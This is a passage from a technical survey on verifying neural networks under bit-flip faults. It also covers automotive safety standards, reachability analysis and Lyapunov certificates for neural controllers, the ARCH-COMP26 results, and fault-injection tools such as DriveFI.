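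Therefore, unless ∃ℝ equals NP, no mixed-integer linear programme of reasonable size can express the problem in general. Wurm's proof uses weights that are shared between two places in the network, as in convolutional layers. It leaves open the case where only one weight is uncertain. Like an NP-hardness result, the theorem concerns the worst case.

### Proofs over bit flips

Single-bit flips avoid this difficulty because each faulty network has fixed weights. An ordinary verifier can check the faulty networks one by one, but there are many of them. An attacker who can flip up to four bits of one 8-bit weight can change it in 162 ways.

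BFAVerifier, a tool by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, checks the possible bit flips in each parameter together. It covers the values the flips can produce with two ranges, one negative and one positive, and bounds the network's output using an extended version of DeepPoly. If a bound is too loose, it splits the range in half and repeats the check. It passes any parameters still undecided to a mixed-integer solver, which gives an exact answer if it has enough time. On a sample of parameters in 8-bit networks, the range method took about 15 hours, compared with 488 hours for checking every flip separately.

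The next table shows results for attacks that flip at most one, two or four bits in any one parameter. Every property in the table was true without faults. The digit properties allow either no change or only a small change to the image.

| Networks | Problems | Proved | Harmful fault found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, retrained, 8-bit | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digits, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
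| Digits, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

In four of five ACAS Xu problems, damage to a single parameter could break a property that the intact network satisfied. But the range method alone proved that 98% to 99.9% of the parameters were harmless, depending on the property. In a network with 13,000 parameters, that leaves between about 13 and 260 to protect. This proof is a firmer basis for selecting weights than a relevance score, because it covers every input in the region and every allowed flip in the parameters it found harmless.

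The largest network in the table has about 130,000 parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as VGG16. An attack on two of its parameters at once could target any of 8.4 billion pairs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues leave floating-point networks to future work and recommend testing them with attacks instead, because attacks that flip an exponent bit so often succeed.

### What the automotive standards ask for

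Functional safety standards, as Kučerák and colleagues explain, require manufacturers to identify how a system can fail, estimate the remaining failure rates, and detect or limit failures that exceed the allowed rate. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour for ASIL D, its strictest level. The system must also respond to a fault before it can cause harm, so a reference-image check once a minute would be too slow for emergency braking.

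Fault injection estimates one of the numbers in this calculation, the fraction of bit flips that lead to a dangerous output. Suppose a device suffers one uncorrected flip every 100,000 hours and 1% of flips lead to a dangerous output. The failure rate is then 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the target. An experiment that measured this percentage with a margin of one percentage point could not show that the device meets the target, because the margin alone amounts to 10⁻⁷ per hour. If error-correcting memory removes 99.9% of the flips, the failure rate and the margin both fall to 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

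ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in vehicles. Besides random hardware faults, it covers development errors and shortcomings of a trained model that runs as designed. It calls for a safety argument from the manufacturer, supported by evidence on the training data, the tests and the system's behaviour in operation. A low rate of harmful bit flips can support the hardware part of this argument, but a network on fault-free hardware may still fail to recognise a pedestrian.

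## Verifying and fault-testing a network inside a control loop

The proofs and tests in the previous sections concern single runs of a network. In a control loop, the network's output affects its next input. The network acts as the controller of a machine, called the plant. It reads the plant's state x, such as its position and speed, and returns a command u. The plant moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. We cannot determine whether the loop is safe from the controller alone, because the same command has different effects on different plants.

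Take a controller with one input and two ReLU neurons:

u = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x) = −0.5x

Suppose the network outputs u = −0.5x. If the next state is x′ = x + u, the state halves at every step. If the motor is five times as strong, x′ = x + 5u = −1.5x, and the state overshoots zero by more each time. The network is the same in both loops, so anything a verifier can prove about the network alone is true in both.

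Errors can also accumulate if they affect a quantity that the controller doesn't observe. A constant error of 0.1 in every command then adds up to 10 after 100 steps. In the first loop, the same error leaves the system 0.2 away from zero, because the controller measures the deviation and corrects for it.

### Computing the reachable states

Reachability analysis computes sets that contain every state the loop can reach:

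1. Choose the set of initial states.
2. Bound the controller's output over the current set, using a relaxation.
3. Push the states and commands through the plant's equations to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Compare this set with the unsafe states, then return to step 2 until the time horizon.

If no set touches the unsafe states, the loop is safe up to the horizon. An overlap is inconclusive, as with any relaxation.

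Suppose x starts between −1 and 1 in the loop x′ = x + u. The command then lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the two intervals puts x′ between −1.5 and 1.5. This calculation allows x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, although the controller returns −0.5 when x is 1. The interval grows by half at every step, while the true range shrinks by half:

| Steps | Separate intervals | Joint linear bounds | True range |
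|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.5 |
| 2 | ±2.25 | ±0.56 | ±0.25 |
| 10 | ±57.7 | ±0.056 | ±0.001 |

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools that combined network bounds with existing programs for analysing plants often produced large overestimates.

### Keeping the dependency between state and command

Joint linear bounds express the command in terms of the state. If x lies between −r and r, relaxing the two ReLUs gives:

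−0.5x − r/4 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + r/4

Adding x to all three parts puts x′ within r/4 of 0.5x, so x′ can't exceed 0.75r. The bound is still loose, but it shrinks at every step. Splitting the range at x = 0 makes both neurons stable and removes the error.

A zonotope does the same through the error terms that x and u share. A Taylor model, which suits nonlinear equations, writes each state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for the remaining error. For x between −1 and 1, for example, a tool can replace sin x with x − x³/6 plus a remainder of at most 1/120 in magnitude. Polynomial zonotopes extend ordinary ones with products of error terms, so they can also represent curved sets.

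The shape that a tool stores between steps also affects how much it overestimates the set of reachable states. If the plant rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees and the tool encloses the result in an upright box, the box is √2 times as wide as the square. After ten such steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although rotation doesn't change the size of the set. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

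Most tools work forward from the initial states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds backward analysis, which computes the states that lead to a given set, and reports that combining the two improves performance.

### The 2026 ARCH competition

Researchers compare reachability tools in ARCH-COMP, an annual competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, performed on 12 benchmarks. The plants follow continuous-time equations. In most benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant between readings. No controller has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers.

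| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it |
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA) | 4 | 5 or 20 s | Three tools proved all three properties, immrax two |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | Three tools proved it |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | Proofs for slow descents, counterexamples for fast ones |
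| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Three tools proved it, immrax refuted it |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | Two tools proved one property, three refuted the other |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools refuted it |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool settled it |
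| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | All four tools proved it for one controller, two for the other |
| Pole on a cart (CartPole) | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller initial set |

The proofs cover short horizons and often tiny sets of initial states. The unicycle starts in a square 0.05 wide, about ten units from its goal. The quadrotor starts from a larger set, with each of its three position coordinates and three velocity components between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA proved the quadrotor property in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved it only for ranges a hundredth as wide.

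In the docking problem, the permitted speed depends on the distance between the spacecraft:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear condition. In the worst initial state, the speed is also only 0.007 below the limit (0.396 against 0.403), so even a slight overestimate makes the result inconclusive. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of initial speeds, which raises the smallest starting margin to about 0.2.

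CartPole is hard to verify because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps. CORA reduced each initial range to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

As with image classifiers, training affects how easily a controller can be verified. The navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds on the first and 2.3 seconds on the second.

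The collision avoidance property is supposed to hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but CORA and CROWN-Reach checked only two fixed rules for choosing it. Under one, the pilot always takes the middle option, and under the other, always the option that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, both tools proved the property under both rules. At 22.5 they proved it only under the middle-option rule, and at 25.5 and above they refuted it under both. The refutations also apply to the full property, because a pilot could follow either rule, but the proofs don't cover a pilot who switches between options.

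### How the model of time changes the answer

immrax assumes that the controller updates its command continuously. In the single pendulum benchmark, the angle must enter a given range within half a second and stay there until the end of the first second. Three tools proved this for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds, while immrax found a counterexample for continuous updates. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had already noted differing results on this benchmark and on attitude control. For attitude control in 2026, immrax's result appears as a refutation in the table of results but as a proof in the text.

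Replacing the continuous equations with a formula for discrete steps can also change whether a property holds. Akinwande and colleagues used forward Euler integration, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step, and found that the property was false in four of their 12 problem instances. Tools proved three of these properties, the single pendulum one and two for TORA, for the continuous version. An engineer therefore has to check that the proof and the deployed system use the same timing.

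### Branch and bound on the whole loop

CLIPPER, the method by Akinwande and colleagues, combines all the time steps into one graph. Each step contains a copy of the controller and a linear enclosure of the plant's equations. CLIPPER can propagate bounds backward from the last state to the first, as CROWN does through the layers of a network, so it keeps the dependencies between steps.

If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the initial states, a neuron or the state at an intermediate step. With 96 subproblems in each case, allowing intermediate splits made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the initial states did.

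In the discrete-time versions of the competition's problems, CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties, failing on the quadrotor and spacecraft docking. It also computed reachable sets for the four instances with false properties, completing ten instances in total, compared with eight for CORA and seven for immrax. CROWN-Reach completed four, but this may understate its ability, because Akinwande and colleagues had to modify its code for discrete time.

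CLIPPER was not always the fastest. On the unicycle, it took 79 seconds and CORA took 13, probably because CLIPPER stores the states at each step as a box, which causes the wrapping effect.

CLIPPER never split a neuron in these problems. Most of the error came from the plant, and only seven of the unicycle controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. In loops like these, a better enclosure of the plant can therefore help more than a better network verifier.

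### Certificates for unbounded time

Reachability analysis proves nothing about what happens after its horizon. A Lyapunov function can prove that a loop converges to a target state and stays there, without following it step by step. It gives each state a number V(x), similar to an energy, which is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else. The loop converges if, for some κ between 0 and 1, every state in a region that the loop cannot leave satisfies:

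V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

For the loop x′ = 0.5x, the function V(x) = x² works with κ = 0.75, because V(x′) = 0.25x².

The condition that the loop can't leave the region needs its own proof. Verifiers work on boxes, and a trajectory can leave a box even while V decreases. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, therefore use only the part of the box where V is below a chosen level ρ. The verifier must prove for every x in the box:

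V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and x′ is in the box

States with V(x) ≥ ρ pass the check automatically. From any other state in the box, the next state is still in the box and has a lower V, so the loop never leaves the part of the box where V(x) < ρ. The verifier only has to analyse one step of the loop, including V itself, which can be another neural network.

The proof becomes difficult near the target, where V and its decrease both approach zero and even slightly loose bounds can make the proof fail. Many proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, so they show that the loop gets close to the target but not that it converges. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a method that includes this neighbourhood.

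A barrier function proves that the loop stays safe, but not that it reaches a target. It gives each state a number h(x) that is at least 0 when the state is safe, and the loop must satisfy:

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

Here α is a positive constant. Suppose h is the distance to the car ahead minus the required minimum, and α is 0.5 per second. With 10 metres to spare, the gap may shrink at up to 5 metres per second, and with none to spare it must not shrink at all. The Cersyve problems described earlier use a discrete-time version of this idea.

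The systems in other published proofs are small, like the Cersyve problems. The worked example by Li and colleagues has two state variables. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a proof for a three-variable system in which a magnet holds an iron ball in the air.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up verification with branch and bound on graphics processors and tests the method on six systems. According to the paper's conclusion, the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

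Researchers also have to find a suitable V, and they often train it together with the controller, using counterexamples from the verifier as new training data. Some choose a network structure that makes V positive automatically, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check, as in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026). The loop may still be safe even if the search for V fails.

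### Injecting faults into the loop

Proofs about a loop usually assume that sensor readings are accurate and on time. Injecting faults shows what happens when they are not. The table gives the effect of three sensor faults on the loop x′ = x + u, starting at x = 1:

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| Readings are 0.2 too high | x settles at −0.2 |
| The reading freezes at 1 | x falls by 0.5 at every step, without limit |
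| Readings arrive three steps late | x swings to −1.25, then to 1.5, then to −1.78, and keeps growing |

In all three cases, the network correctly multiplies its input by −0.5. The frozen value is also a normal reading, so a range check on the sensor would not detect the fault.

A proof can cover inaccurate readings by treating the error as an extra input. If V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + d for every allowed error, a loop that starts with V at or below d/κ stays there. With V(x) = |x| and readings that are off by at most 0.2, κ is 0.5 and d is 0.1, so x stays within 0.2 of zero. Covering late readings takes more computation, because the model must include past readings as extra state variables.

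The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. Suppose x must stay between −1 and 1. If the reading freezes at the start, when x is 1, x leaves this range after five steps. If it freezes three steps later, when x is 0.125, x takes 19 steps to leave the range. Most randomly timed short faults would therefore do no harm, and a random campaign could miss the dangerous ones.

AVFI, which Jha, Banerjee and colleagues presented in 2018, tested a neural network driving a simulated car by injecting faults. It could corrupt sensor data, delay signals between components, or introduce faults into the hardware and the network itself. The researchers measured the effect on the whole trip, for instance as traffic violations per kilometre, so a wrong output changes the result little if the car recovers.

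In 2019, Jha and colleagues introduced DriveFI, which uses a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model of how the system's variables influence one another, to predict which faults, at which moments, would leave the car too little room to stop. It then injects those faults in the simulator. In tests on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu, the researchers reported finding 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none.

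These counts show that a guided search can be much faster, but they don't show how often dangerous faults would occur in a car, because DriveFI selects harmful cases rather than sampling at random. Random injection can estimate a failure rate under its fault model.

### Simulation, proof and cameras

A simulator can run the complete driving software, including parts that no verifier can handle, and engineers can replay the trajectory of each failure it finds. In the airplane benchmark, JuliaReach showed a violation within seven control steps from a single starting point, with every variable at its highest value. In the docking benchmark, simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but nobody has proved it for the full initial set.

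A reachability proof covers every starting state and every disturbance in the model, including combinations that no one thought to simulate. It doesn't cover anything outside the model, such as a delayed message or a worn brake.

Cameras make both methods harder to use. A simulator has to generate realistic images, and a failure that depends on real glare or dirt may never appear in simulation. A proof needs equations that link the machine's position to every pixel. Researchers can use a generative network for this, but the verifier then has to analyse a large image network at every time step.

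Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency braking system of this kind, which Cai, Fan and Bak had studied in 2025. The state is just the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed. A generative network turns the distance and four random numbers into an image, and the controller chooses the braking force 20 times a second. The car must stop before it reaches the obstacle.

Cai and colleagues divided the possible states into 10,000 cells. They ran 5,000 simulations per cell to find failures, then tried to prove the remaining cells safe by analysing up to three control steps together. This left 3,868 cells with neither a failure nor a proof.

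CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these cells safe, using 120 hours on a graphics processor. Some cells needed no analysis of the network, because the car would stop in time even if the controller never braked. For others, CLIPPER bounded the images, the controller and the car's motion over many steps. The other 2,752 cells are still undecided. Akinwande and colleagues expect that settling them will require splitting the controller's neurons, which CLIPPER can do but never did in their experiments.
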